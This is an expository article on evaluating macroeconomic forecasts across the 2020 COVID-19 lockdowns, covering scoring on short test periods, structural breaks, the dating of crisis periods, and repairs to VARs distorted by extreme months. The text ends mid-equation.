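# Forecasting economic series across the COVID-19 lockdowns, and judging forecasts on short test periods

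## Forecasts, test periods and the economic data of 2020

Economic forecasters estimate figures that statistical offices have not yet published, such as next quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) or next month's unemployment rate. Central banks and finance ministries set policy partly on these estimates, and they can choose among many methods, from a plain average of past growth to statistical models with a hundred or more input series. To choose, they usually run each method over a stretch of past data and prefer the one whose errors were smallest on average.

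The lockdowns of 2020 made that record hard to interpret. Within a few months, governments closed and then reopened large parts of their economies, and output and employment moved far more than they ever had in the data economists had used to build their models. Anyone who has compared forecasters since then has had to decide how to treat those months. Many researchers now score forecasts separately for the periods before, during and after the lockdowns, which leaves some periods with only a handful of observations.

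### Growth rates and their revisions

Forecasters of output mostly predict its growth. If $Y_t$ is GDP in quarter $t$, adjusted for prices and season, the quarterly growth rate is $g_t = 100\,(Y_t/Y_{t-1} - 1)$. Eurostat, in *GDP main aggregates and employment estimates for the third quarter of 2020* (2020), put euro area growth at 0.1% in the last quarter of 2019, followed by −3.7%, −11.7% and +12.5% in the first three quarters of 2020. The 12.5% rise did not fully offset the 11.7% fall because it applied to a smaller base, and GDP in the third quarter was still 4.4% below its level at the end of 2019.

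The same data give different growth rates under other conventions. Euro area GDP was 14.7% lower in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, and 4.3% lower in the third. North American sources often quote annualised rates, which show how much GDP would change over a year if the quarterly growth rate $g_t$ continued, $100\,[(1+g_t/100)^4-1]$. The Government of Nova Scotia's *EU and Euro Area GDP, Q3 2020* (2020) gave annualised rates of −39.5% for the second quarter and +61.1% for the third, based on Eurostat's first October estimate.

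At ordinary growth rates, annualising quarterly growth multiplies a forecast error by about four and its square by about sixteen, so a reader cannot compare raw average errors from two studies without knowing whether each used quarterly or annualised rates. In 2020, annualising multiplied the fall by a little over three and the rebound by nearly five.

Official figures also change after publication. Eurostat's *GDP and employment flash estimates for the second quarter of 2020* (2020) put the second-quarter fall in GDP at 12.1% in August. *GDP and employment flash estimates for the third quarter of 2020* (2020) revised it to 11.8% in November, and by December the figure was 11.7%. The total revision of 0.4 percentage points is several times the growth in the last quarter before the pandemic. Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a vintage, and a strict test gives each model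 only the vintage that a forecaster could have had at the time. The tester must also choose which vintage to score the forecasts against.

Revisions never corrected some measurement problems in the 2020 data. In *The Employment Situation* (2020), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a US unemployment rate of 14.7% for April 2020 and noted that interviewers had recorded many laid-off workers as employed but absent. Counting them as unemployed would have raised the rate before seasonal adjustment by almost 5 percentage points. The agency left the answers as recorded, as it normally does.

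### The size of the swings

The euro area's fall and rebound were the sharpest since the series began in 1995. Siliverstovs, an economist at the Bank of Latvia, uses a slightly earlier vintage of the data, in which GDP fell about 11.8 points and then rose about 12.5. He observes that at the trough, real GDP was back at its 2005 level, and that even the first-quarter decline, the mildest of the three quarterly changes, was comparable to that in the worst quarter of the Great Recession. In the Eurostat table, second-quarter GDP fell 17.8% in Spain and 13.8% in France, but only 3.9% in Finland.

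US payrolls fell by 20.5 million in April 2020, after a gain of 251,000 in February, and the unemployment rate rose by 10.3 percentage points that month. Both were the largest moves on record. Industrial production fell 11.2%, the largest monthly drop in the index's 101-year history, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2020). From November to February, it had moved by no more than 0.9% in any month. Consumer spending dropped 6.9% in March and 13.6% in April (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *April 2020 Personal Income and Outlays*, 2020), then rose 8.2% in May (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Personal Income and Outlays*, 2020).

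Some series moved less. The price index for the same consumer spending fell by 0.5% in April, which was large for prices but smaller than the 1.1% fall in November 2008. Euro area employment fell only 3.0% in the second quarter because government schemes kept people on payrolls, while hours worked fell 13.6%. Forecasters of employment and of hours therefore faced very different tests that quarter.

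Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, measures the shock across many series at once. Economists often condense a large panel of monthly US data into a few common factors, which are weighted averages that capture the series' shared movements. The first of these tracks real activity. It was four standard deviations from its mean in the 2008 financial crisis and 19 in March 2020, in the unadjusted data. After a standard procedure for removing outliers, it was still 13 standard deviations below its mean. The first financial factor, by contrast, reached about the same value as in October 2008.

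### Horizons, nowcasts and the forecasters

Every forecast has an origin, the last data point known when the forecaster makes it, and a horizon $h$, the number of months or quarters from there to the target. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the forecast as $\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$, where $\mathcal{X}_t$ is everything known at the origin $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A nowcast is an estimate of the current quarter, or of one that has just ended but has no official figure yet, and it can use monthly indicators from within that quarter.

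The US Survey of Professional Forecasters shows how much later information can improve a forecast. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), taken before the lockdowns, the median forecast for second-quarter GDP growth was +2.1% at an annual rate, and the panel put the chance of a fall at 14.9%. Three months later, in the *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), the median for the same quarter was −32.2% and the chance of a fall was 98.1%. According to Eurostat's table, US GDP fell 9.0% in that quarter, or roughly 31.4% at an annual rate. The February forecast missed by more than 33 percentage points and the May nowcast by less than one. This difference reflects the information available at each date rather than a change in the panel's skill, so scores are comparable only between forecasts with the same horizon and, near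 the target date, the same information.

Besides surveys of this kind, a few statistical forecasters recur throughout the literature:

- The no-change forecast, also called the random walk or naïve forecast, repeats the last known value: $\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$.
- The historical mean predicts the average of all growth rates observed so far.
- An autoregression (AR) predicts a series from its own recent values. An AR(1) uses one past value, $y_t = c + \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, and an AR(3) uses three.
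- A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several series together, so that each depends on the past of all of them.
- A dynamic factor model assumes that a few unobserved factors drive many series. In Ng's notation $X_{it} - \mu_i = \Lambda_i' F_t + e_{it}$, where $F_t$ holds the common factors, $\Lambda_i$ holds series $i$'s sensitivity to them, and $e_{it}$ is what is peculiar to that series. The forecaster estimates the factors from timely monthly indicators and reads off GDP.

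The simplest of these mostly serve as benchmarks, but they can be hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series is a random walk, the no-change forecast is the best possible, and any model that scores better has done so by luck.

### Scoring forecasts on unseen data

A model with enough parameters can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Economists therefore rely on out-of-sample evaluation, which scores forecasts only on observations that were not used to estimate the model. The common procedure moves the forecast origin forward one period at a time. At each origin, the researcher estimates the model on data up to that point, forecasts $h$ periods ahead, and records the error once the outcome is known. The estimation sample can either expand, keeping its starting date and adding an observation at each step, or roll, keeping its length by also dropping the oldest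 observation. This choice matters after 2020 because the extreme values of the lockdown quarters can distort a model's estimated parameters, and an expanding sample keeps those quarters permanently while a rolling sample eventually drops them.

*A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) is a recent example of the expanding kind. Its data cover ten US quarterly series from 1959 to the third quarter of 2025, but its first forecast origin is the last quarter of 2020. It therefore compares 19 models on at most 19 quarters at a horizon of one quarter and 16 at a horizon of four. The test period is the stretch of scored observations, and $P$ is the number of forecasts in it.

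The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. A loss function turns it into a penalty, usually the squared loss $e_t^2$ or the absolute loss $|e_t|$. Averaging the squared losses gives the mean squared forecast error,

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P} e_t^2,$$

and its square root, the RMSE, is back in the units of the data. The relative MSFE is a model's MSFE divided by the benchmark's, so that a value below 1 favours the model. The loss differential $d_t$ is the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other for the same observation.

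The example below uses actual euro area growth rates and invented forecasts. The benchmark predicts 0.3% every quarter, roughly what a historical mean would predict, and the model uses monthly indicators. The difference $d$ is the model's squared error minus the benchmark's.

| Quarter | Actual growth | Benchmark forecast | Model forecast | Benchmark squared error | Model squared error | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
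| 2019 Q4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2020 Q1 | −3.7 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 16.00 | 4.00 | −12.00 |
| 2020 Q2 | −11.7 | 0.3 | −8.7 | 144.00 | 9.00 | −135.00 |
| 2020 Q3 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 148.84 | 16.00 | −132.84 |
| Average | | | | 77.22 | 7.31 | −69.91 |

The benchmark's RMSE is 8.8 points and the model's is 2.7. The relative MSFE is 7.31/77.22, or about 0.09, so the model is far more accurate on average. In the one calm quarter, however, the model's squared error was six times the benchmark's. That quarter barely affects the average, because squaring makes the benchmark's 12-point miss in the second quarter of 2020 count as much as 3,600 misses of 0.2 points. Under absolute loss, it would count as much as 60 such misses. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the last two quarters account for 95% of the benchmark's total squared error and still 85% of its total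 absolute error.

A model's relative score also depends on the benchmark. A no-change forecast of growth would have predicted −11.7% for the third quarter of 2020 and missed by 24.2 points, twice the miss of the constant forecast. Against that benchmark, the model's relative score for the quarter falls from 0.11 to 0.03, though its own forecast is the same. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of nowcasts for Singapore's GDP, reports its RMSEs relative to three benchmarks (random walk, AR(3) and dynamic factor model), so readers can see how much a result depends on the choice. Many studies report a relative RMSE, which is the square root of the relative MSFE, so a 10% gain in RMSE is a 19% gain in MSFE.

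### A few quarters against many

Real comparisons behave much like the invented one. Siliverstovs set a dynamic factor model with five monthly indicators against the historical mean, nowcasting euro area GDP growth from the first quarter of 2006 to the third quarter of 2020, 59 quarters in all. Even without the pandemic the model's pooled score, one average over calm and crisis together, looked excellent, with an MSFE 61% below the benchmark's. In expansions, however, its MSFE was 0.088 against 0.066 for the historical mean, a third worse. The whole advantage came from the recessions. Adding three quarters of 2020 then raised the historical mean's MSFE in recessions from 2.1 to 24.5, some 370 times its value in expansions. (He used a single vintage from November 2020 throughout, so the exercise gives the model cleaner data than a nowcaster in 2009 would have had.)

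His remedy is to report expansions and recessions separately. Other papers similarly treat the pandemic separately, but they choose different dates. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) separates the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021, which its rule selects by the size of the models' squared errors. *MACROCAST* (2026), which tests a forecaster pretrained on large collections of time series, excludes January to June 2020 from its test period of 1999 to 2024. *LGB+* (2026), which tests a machine-learning method against econometric models and the professional survey, reports one score for the 51 quarters from 2007 to 2019 and another for the time after the pandemic.

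Scoring the lockdown quarters separately keeps them from dominating the results, but it leaves very small samples. The crisis lasts three quarters on Siliverstovs's dating and eight on the widest of these datings. The years since provide a couple of dozen quarters at most, and fewer at longer forecast horizons. One lucky or unlucky quarter can change an average over so few errors a good deal, and the formal tests of equal accuracy, including the best known, the Diebold-Mariano test, rely on approximations that suit much longer test periods. Researchers cannot lengthen the crisis sample by going further back because, as Ng notes, the flu pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968–69 brought no lockdown.

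## Outliers, structural breaks and changes in volatility

Economists often call the events of 2020 a regime shift, a term that covers several kinds of change with different consequences for forecasts made after the lockdowns. A model that worked in 2019 should work again in 2022 if 2020 was only a run of outliers. If the lockdowns changed the economy permanently, the model is out of date and its earlier accuracy is a poor guide to its later accuracy.

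### Five kinds of change

Each kind alters one part of the AR(1) model, which is easiest to see with the model written around its mean $\mu$:

$$y_t - \mu = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The slope $\phi$ is the share of a deviation from the mean that remains in the next quarter, and the shocks $\varepsilon_t$ average zero. Let $\tau$ be the quarter in which the outlier, structural break or change in volatility occurs, and let $1(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

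An additive outlier disturbs one observation and nothing else. If $x_t$ follows the model above, the published series is

$$y_t = x_t + \omega\,1(t=\tau).$$

A year later the series follows $x_t$ again, so a forecaster can use the old model unchanged, provided the unusual quarter has not distorted its estimated parameters.

A shift in mean moves the value to which the series returns:

$$y_t - \mu_t = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu + \delta\,1(t \ge \tau).$$

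A year later, the old model's forecasts are still biased in the same direction. Their average error at horizon $h$ is $(1-\phi^h)\,\delta$, which approaches the full shift $\delta$ as the horizon lengthens.

A change in slope alters how fast deviations fade:

$$y_t - \mu = \phi_t\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \phi_t = \phi + \gamma\,1(t \ge \tau).$$

The old model's error one quarter ahead is now $\gamma\,(y_t-\mu)$ plus the usual shock. The first term is close to zero when the series is near its mean, so a forecaster may not notice a change in slope until the next large disturbance.

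A temporary rise in shock variance leaves the forecasting formula alone and makes the shocks larger for $k$ quarters:

$$y_t - \mu = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + s_t\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad s_t = s > 1 \text{ for } \tau \le t < \tau + k, \text{ otherwise } 1.$$

Unlike an additive outlier, a large shock here feeds into the following quarters, but with $\phi = 0.5$ only 6% of it is left after a year. The old point forecasts are then fine, and so is the stated margin of error if the variance has fallen back.

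In Markov switching, the series moves between recurring regimes, each with its own mean and shock size:

$$y_t - \mu_{R_t} = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu_{R_{t-1}}) + s_{R_t}\,\varepsilon_t.$$

The regime $R_t$ is unobserved, and the chance of each regime next quarter depends only on the current one. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (Qin and Qu, 2026) starts from the assumption, based on earlier US estimates, that a recession has a 50% chance of continuing into the next quarter and an expansion a 94% chance. With those values, the probability of a recession four quarters ahead is about 14% if the economy is in recession now and 10% if it is not. The current regime therefore has little effect on a forecast a year ahead, but the forecast always allows for some chance of recession.

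Only the shifts in mean and slope are structural breaks, because only they are permanent. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, describe an intermediate case, a temporary change whose effect is multiplied by a constant factor each period. A factor of 0 gives the additive outlier and a factor of 1 gives the permanent shift in mean. To detect changes between these two, they recommend a factor of 0.7, which leaves about a quarter of the initial effect after four periods.

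### Three hard cases

Euro area GDP fits none of the five neatly. In levels, the second quarter of 2020 looks like a temporary change. With the last quarter of 2019 at 100, GDP fell to 85 and was back near 96 one quarter later. In growth rates, the same event is two extreme values of opposite sign, −11.7% and +12.5%. After the second quarter, an AR(1) for growth with a mean of 0.3% and a slope of 0.5 forecasts a further fall of 5.7% and misses the rebound by 18 points. A forecaster who treated the second quarter as an additive outlier would have predicted growth of 0.3% and missed by 12 points. The variance equation can accommodate both quarters, but only as a shock of −10 points followed by one of +18, with the change of sign left to chance. Forecasters in June 2020 had reason to expect that change because they knew businesses were reopening.

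Markov switching models have a different difficulty with 2020 because they need regimes that recur. Qin and Qu explain that when the shock variance is the same in both regimes, one huge negative value can pull the estimated recession mean so low that mild recessions look like expansions. In *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a standard two-regime model of US output no longer identifies any other recession when the sample includes 2020. *On the Relationship between Markov Switching Models and Fuzzy Clustering* (2023) avoids the problem by ending its sample in the first quarter of 2020. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) instead lets every recession have its own depth and duration, which handles 2020 but makes each recession less informative about the next.

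Inflation changed more slowly. The US twelve-month rate of consumer price inflation rose from below 2% in January 2021 to about 9% in June 2022, and was between 3% and 4% at the end of 2023. It stayed above its old mean for too long to be an additive outlier, and a brief period of high variance would have pushed it down about as often as up. Some of the persistence comes from the way the rate is calculated, since a single month's jump in prices stays in the twelve-month rate for a year. An outlier in the monthly rate therefore looks like a shift in mean in the annual rate. But prices kept rising fast for many months, so the monthly rate shifted too. A forecaster who concluded in June 2022 that the mean had shifted permanently would have predicted about 9% for the following June and been wrong by six points. A forecaster who had expected a quick return to 2% throughout would have been close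 for that month, but only after a year of large errors. In hindsight, the best description is probably a shift that later reversed.

Output and prices were in different regimes during those years. Qin and Qu's model, which uses 94 US series on output, employment and hours, gives a recession probability of zero from the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2024. For forecasting GDP, 2022 belongs to the calm period after the shock, even though the disturbance to inflation peaked that year.

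A total can also return to its old level while its parts do not. Euro area GDP was back at its pre-pandemic level in the last quarter of 2021, according to *Latest News* from EABCN, whose academic committee dates euro area recessions. A year later, the committee still found notable differences between countries' recoveries. Suppose that services fell from 60% of output before the pandemic to 55% afterwards, while goods rose from 40% to 45%. An AR(1) for total output may show no break at all. But a model that estimates total growth from factory output now needs a weight of 0.45 on goods instead of 0.40, so it has a break in slope. Whether there was a break depends on the model as well as on the series. Qin and Qu give a real example of what totals can hide. Their two-regime model essentially missed the US recession of the early 2000s when they fitted it to total GDP, but detected it when they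 used 30 components.

### Why a few quarters cannot settle the question

Two of the equations can produce the same short path. Suppose the slope is 0.5, shocks normally have a standard deviation of 1, and growth is at its old mean just before the event. Over the next three periods, growth is 3, 1 and 2 points below that mean. The table shows the values of $\varepsilon_t$ that produce this path in each equation.

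| Quarter | Deviation from old mean | $\varepsilon_t$ if the mean fell by 2 | $\varepsilon_t$ if shocks doubled in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

None of these values exceeds 1.5 standard deviations, so neither explanation requires anything unusual. But the forecast for four quarters later is 2 points below the old mean if the mean has shifted, and 0.1 points below it if only the variance rose.

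Comparing likelihoods does little to distinguish the shift in mean from the doubled shocks. If the size of the shift is unknown in advance and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 3, the path is about 1.3 times as probable under the shift in mean as under the doubled shocks. This variance makes the first quarter equally uncertain under both equations. The ratio rises to about six if the shift is exactly −2, but a forecaster could only have chosen that value after seeing the path.

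More data would help a forecaster tell the two explanations apart, but slowly. After a shift of −2, the old model overpredicts by 1 point a quarter on average. If shocks are back to their normal size and everything else about the model is known, the forecaster needs about eight more quarters for an 80% chance of detecting that bias at the 5% level. If shocks stay twice as large, the forecaster needs about 31.

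Chen and Liu show that at the last point of a series, the estimated effect equals the model's final residual whether the analyst assumes an additive outlier, a permanent shift, a temporary change or one large shock that feeds through the model. No statistic computed from the series can therefore tell them apart. Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test for instability that works even when the suspect period contains a single observation. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, explain that in the simplest case the analyst compares the squared residual in the suspect quarter with those from the quarters before it. A very large value is evidence that something changed, but it could equally well come from an outlier, a burst of variance or the first quarter of a lasting break.

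Ng's work on monthly US data shows how much results can depend on the choice. She argues for another reading, in which the pandemic added a new shock to an otherwise unchanged economy. To the usual factor model she adds a term $\Gamma_i V_t$, where $V_t$ is a virus factor that is zero before March 2020 and $\Gamma_i$ is series $i$'s sensitivity to it. She removes the virus's effect in four ways, using counts of hospitalisations, cases and deaths. In one version, she attributes everything that happened in April 2020 to economic causes, and the resulting measure of real activity plunges that month and is still negative at the end of the year. In the other three, she attributes part of April's change to the virus, and the measure shows no such plunge and is higher in December than in February. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) lets users either treat real-economy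 series as missing for 2020 and 2021 or keep them as they are.

### Dating the lockdown period

Anyone who scores forecasts "during" and "after" the lockdowns also has to choose the dates. Wuhan's lockdown ran from 23 January to 8 April 2020, Italy's first ran from 9 March to 18 May, and India's began on 25 March. In quarterly data, Wuhan's lockdown falls mainly in the first quarter and India's almost entirely in the second.

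The most direct approach is to date the policy itself. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes the Oxford tracker, which recorded restrictions in 185 countries daily from the start of 2020 to the end of 2022. Volunteers scored each policy on a short scale, such as 0 (open as normal) to 3 (closed at every level) for schools. The tracker's stringency index rescales such scores to 0–100 and averages them. The start of the restrictions is easy to date this way. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues) found that most governments moved to a high level of restrictions within the same two weeks of mid-March 2020. The end is much harder to date, because about 80% of countries had relaxed their workplace rules by December 2020 and 40% of all countries had tightened them again.

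An analyst must still pick a cut-off on the index, and the scores are coarse. When rules differed within a country, the tracker recorded the strictest, so one locked-down region could raise the score of a country that was mostly open. Britain and France had the same score for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, although only the French had to fill in a form to go out.

Recession dates measure the economy's response instead. In the United States, the accepted dates come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) put the monthly peak in February 2020 but the quarterly peak in the last quarter of 2019, because output fell so fast in March that it pulled down the whole first quarter. January and February 2020 therefore count as expansion in the monthly dates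 but as recession in the quarterly dates. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) put the trough in April 2020, which makes this two-month recession the shortest on record. The trough marks the point at which activity stopped falling, and the committee added that it did not mean a return to normal. Recession dates therefore assign the whole recovery to "after".

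The CEPR-EABCN Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee took longer to date the end of the recession. In March 2021, its *Erratic evolution of the euro area economy* (2021) described the rebound in the third quarter of 2020 as possibly just "a reprieve". The committee suspected that output was following the waves of restrictions rather than any momentum of its own. In November 2021, it dated the trough to the second quarter of 2020 and counted the declines of the following winter as part of an "unsteady expansion".

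A statistical break test estimates the break dates from the series being forecast. The standard method, by Bai and Perron, tries every way of dividing the sample into segments and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals (surveyed in Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). Each segment must contain at least a set share of the sample. With a share of 10% and the 59 quarters of Siliverstovs's study, the minimum is six quarters, twice the length of his crisis period. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) applies the method to monthly vehicle registrations in New Zealand with a minimum of ten months, five times the length of the US recession. With minimums this long, the test cannot isolate the lockdown and must group it with calmer months before or after it. The estimated dates are also imprecise, although large breaks are easier to date than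 small ones. As a sample grows, the error shrinks as a share of the sample but not as a number of months.

The method does better with many series at once. *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels* (2021) finds a break in stock markets' response to the pandemic in the first week of April 2020, about when most central banks announced support. Share prices reacted to news of the virus before the break but not after it. The markets' post-break period therefore began in the same quarter that GDP reached its lowest point.

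The three approaches also differ in what a forecaster could have known at the time.

| Way of dating | Start of "during" | End of "during" | When the dates were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stringency | Mid-March 2020 in most countries | Varies, with many reversals | Within about a week |
| NBER, monthly | March 2020 | April 2020 | Start in June 2020, end in July 2021 |
| Euro area committee, quarterly | 2020 Q1 | 2020 Q2 | Start in September 2020, end in November 2021 |
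| Break test | Estimated from the series | Estimated, subject to the minimum segment | Only after enough later data |

Only the policy index was available almost immediately, and Hale and colleagues report that large revisions to it were rare. Faster rules for spotting recessions would have been of limited use in 2020. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) selects two rules that use first-published GDP figures and signal US recessions about three months after they start, compared with an average of 6.3 months for the NBER's announcements since 1979. The 2020 recession had ended within three months. Sikand and Zhang also chose their rules on a sample that includes 2020, so a forecaster that spring could not have had them in the same form.

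Dates set in hindsight can be used to sort old forecasts into groups, but not to produce them. For example, a method that switches between a calm model and a crisis model on the NBER's dates relies on an end date that the NBER did not announce until July 2021. Even for sorting, the choice of dates can decide the result. Both committees' dates put the third quarter of 2020 in the expansion, whereas Siliverstovs counts it in the crisis. If that quarter opens a twenty-quarter "after" period, the 12.2-point miss of a constant 0.3% forecast adds 7.4 to the forecast's MSFE, more than a hundred times the historical mean's MSFE in Siliverstovs's expansions. An analyst could therefore make a model look much better by moving the boundary one quarter.

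## How the lockdown data distort forecasting models, and the repairs

Forecasters normally re-estimate their models as new data arrive. Including the lockdown quarters can change a model's parameters so much that it forecasts badly even in calm periods. Econometricians proposed several repairs within about a year. Most of these repairs give similar central forecasts and differ mainly in the amount of uncertainty around them.

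### Onset, rebound and aftermath

Schorfheide and Song (2021) published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so their paper, *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, gives an unusually clean record of how the errors developed. Their VAR covers eight monthly and three quarterly US series, and treats monthly GDP as an unobserved series whose three-month averages match the official quarterly figures. They designed the model in 2015, and their only change for the pandemic was to estimate its parameters on data ending in January 2020.

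At the end of April 2020, the latest monthly figures for output and jobs were for March. Industrial production had fallen 3.9% and the unemployment rate had risen from 3.5% to 4.4%. The model used these data to forecast a 2.8% fall in second-quarter GDP and an average unemployment rate of 5.2%. In the data Schorfheide and Song use, GDP actually fell 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. Re-estimating the model on everything available in April gave almost the same forecasts, because the extreme data did not exist yet. The professional forecasters came much closer on GDP. They had a week or two longer to gather information and could use judgement to adjust their models' output.

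A month later, with the April data added, the model erred in the other direction. Shocks in the pre-pandemic data had long-lasting effects, so the model projected that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. Over that period, GDP returned to its late-2019 level and unemployment fell below 6%. The extreme months had not affected the parameters, which were estimated entirely from older data. The forecast failed because the model projected the effects of the lockdown to last as long as those of an ordinary recession.

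Adding the April data to the estimation sample made the extrapolation worse. The median forecast for GDP at the end of 2020 was about 20% below the December 2019 level under the old parameters, and more than 40% below after re-estimation. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, report a similar failure in a VAR of 16 monthly US series with constant shock variance. With data to April 2020, its median forecast of payroll growth in May was −136% at an annual rate, but payrolls rose that month. The annual rate is twelve times the monthly change in logs, so it can be below −100%. The forecast implied a further fall of about 11% in one month.

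Schorfheide and Song's model produced good forecasts again from July 2020, still with its old parameters. Its July forecast was that GDP would regain its late-2019 level in the second half of 2021. The median professional forecast was 3% to 5% lower and turned out less accurate. By then most forecasters had to decide how to update their parameter estimates, because any sample that runs past the spring of 2020 contains the extreme months.

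### How two quarters outweigh a hundred

The AR(1) shows why so few observations matter so much. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that growth averages zero in calm times. The least-squares estimate of the slope is then

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\sum y_{t-1}y_t}{\sum y_{t-1}^2} = \sum w_t\,\frac{y_t}{y_{t-1}}, \qquad w_t = \frac{y_{t-1}^2}{\sum y_{t-1}^2}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the ratios of each quarter's growth to the previous quarter's, with weights proportional to the square of the previous quarter's growth. A quarter with growth of −11.8% therefore gets almost 400 times the weight of a quarter with growth of 0.6%.

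The example starts from 100 calm quarters with a slope of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the sum of squares is about 100 × 0.36 = 36 and the sum of products is 0.3 × 36 = 10.8. A fall of 11.8%, a rebound of 12.5% and one average quarter follow. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with growth of −3.7%, the euro area's figure for the first quarter of 2020, inserted between the calm quarters and the fall.

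| Latest quarter in the sample | $\sum y_{t-1}y_t$ | $\sum y_{t-1}^2$ | Slope | Slope if −3.7% precedes the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last calm quarter | 10.8 | 36.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fall, −11.8% | 10.8 | 36.0 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Rebound, +12.5% | −136.7 | 175.2 | −0.78 | −0.49 |
| Average quarter, 0% | −136.7 | 331.5 | −0.41 | −0.27 |

In the main example, the fall alone doesn't change the slope, because the quarter before it was exactly average. When the rebound is added as an outcome, its product with the fall is −147.5, which far outweighs the total of 10.8 from a hundred calm quarters. The pair formed by the fall and the rebound then has 79% of the weight, and the slope drops to about −0.8. A quarter later, the rebound becomes a predictor and adds 156 to the sum of squares but nothing to the sum of products, so the slope shrinks in size to about −0.4.

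In the last column, two falls in a row push the slope above 1. An AR(1) with a slope of 1.1 is explosive, so after a fall of 11.8% it forecasts a fall of 13% and larger falls every quarter after that. A forecaster who re-estimated the model in the summer of 2020 could therefore have projected an endless collapse. Re-estimating it that autumn could have produced a forecast of growth that changes direction every quarter.

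The distortion affects scores long after the lockdowns. In later calm quarters, an AR(1) with the correct slope has an MSFE of 0.33 against 0.36 for the historical mean, a relative MSFE of 0.91. With the distorted slope of −0.41, its MSFE is 0.51 and its relative MSFE is 1.42. The historical mean hardly changes because the fall and the rebound nearly cancel. So the same model can beat or lose to the historical mean depending on how the researcher treated a few observations from 2020.

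The lockdown data also raise the estimated standard deviation of the shocks from 0.57 to 1.64, which widens a 90% forecast band for the next quarter from about ±0.9 to ±2.7 points. Waiting for more data would not fix the estimated slope, which would still be slightly negative after another 300 years of calm quarters.

Larger models have the same weakness. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, estimated a VAR of US employment, consumption and prices on 378 months of data, only the last three from the pandemic. They used Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before the data are seen. Their prior pulls the coefficients towards a simple pattern, and the data determine how strongly. Including the three extreme months sharply weakened this pull, which let the coefficients move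 to fit those months, and the model's estimated responses to an unemployment shock became explosive.

The lockdown data do not always damage central forecasts, however. In January and July 2021, Schorfheide and Song compared estimates from the full sample with estimates that left out the extreme months. The median forecasts were very similar, and including those months mainly widened the forecast bands. By then their sample contained the recovery as well as the collapse, whereas Lenza and Primiceri's ended in May 2020.

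### Leaving out the extreme months

The simplest repair is to drop the extreme observations. In the AR(1) example, this means dropping three pairs, because each extreme quarter appears once as an outcome and once as a predictor, and the two extremes share one pair. The slope then returns to 0.3.

Schorfheide and Song drop months by marking them as missing. Their estimation method already infers monthly GDP from quarterly figures, so it can fill other gaps in the same way. For the forecasts of 2020 they used a milder version, ending the estimation sample in January but still using all the later data to set each forecast's starting point. An extreme month could then affect the starting point but not the model's estimated parameters.

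Using pre-pandemic parameters worked well from July 2020 onwards, but Ng objected that this could not last because the estimates would become steadily more out of date. Schorfheide and Song eventually recommended dropping only March to June 2020 and using all later data, which answers Ng's objection. In the published version of their study, *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2024), they still describe excluding a few extreme months as promising.

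They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. They had only 17 monthly forecast dates and six quarters of survey forecasts, so they compared plotted paths instead of computing average scores. Circumstances also helped the model. Its forecasts of slow recoveries turned out about right because, as they explain, governments lifted restrictions only gradually. Like the professional forecasters, the model missed the rise in inflation in 2021, predicting about 2% throughout.

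Dropping months also requires the analyst to decide which months were abnormal. That was easy for April 2020 but would be harder in a slower crisis. The main objection, raised by Lenza and Primiceri, concerns uncertainty.

### Scaling up the shocks and letting them shrink

Lenza and Primiceri keep the extreme months but let the model's shocks be larger in them. For a VAR with one lag, their equation is

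$$y_t = c + B\,y_{t-1} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t,$$

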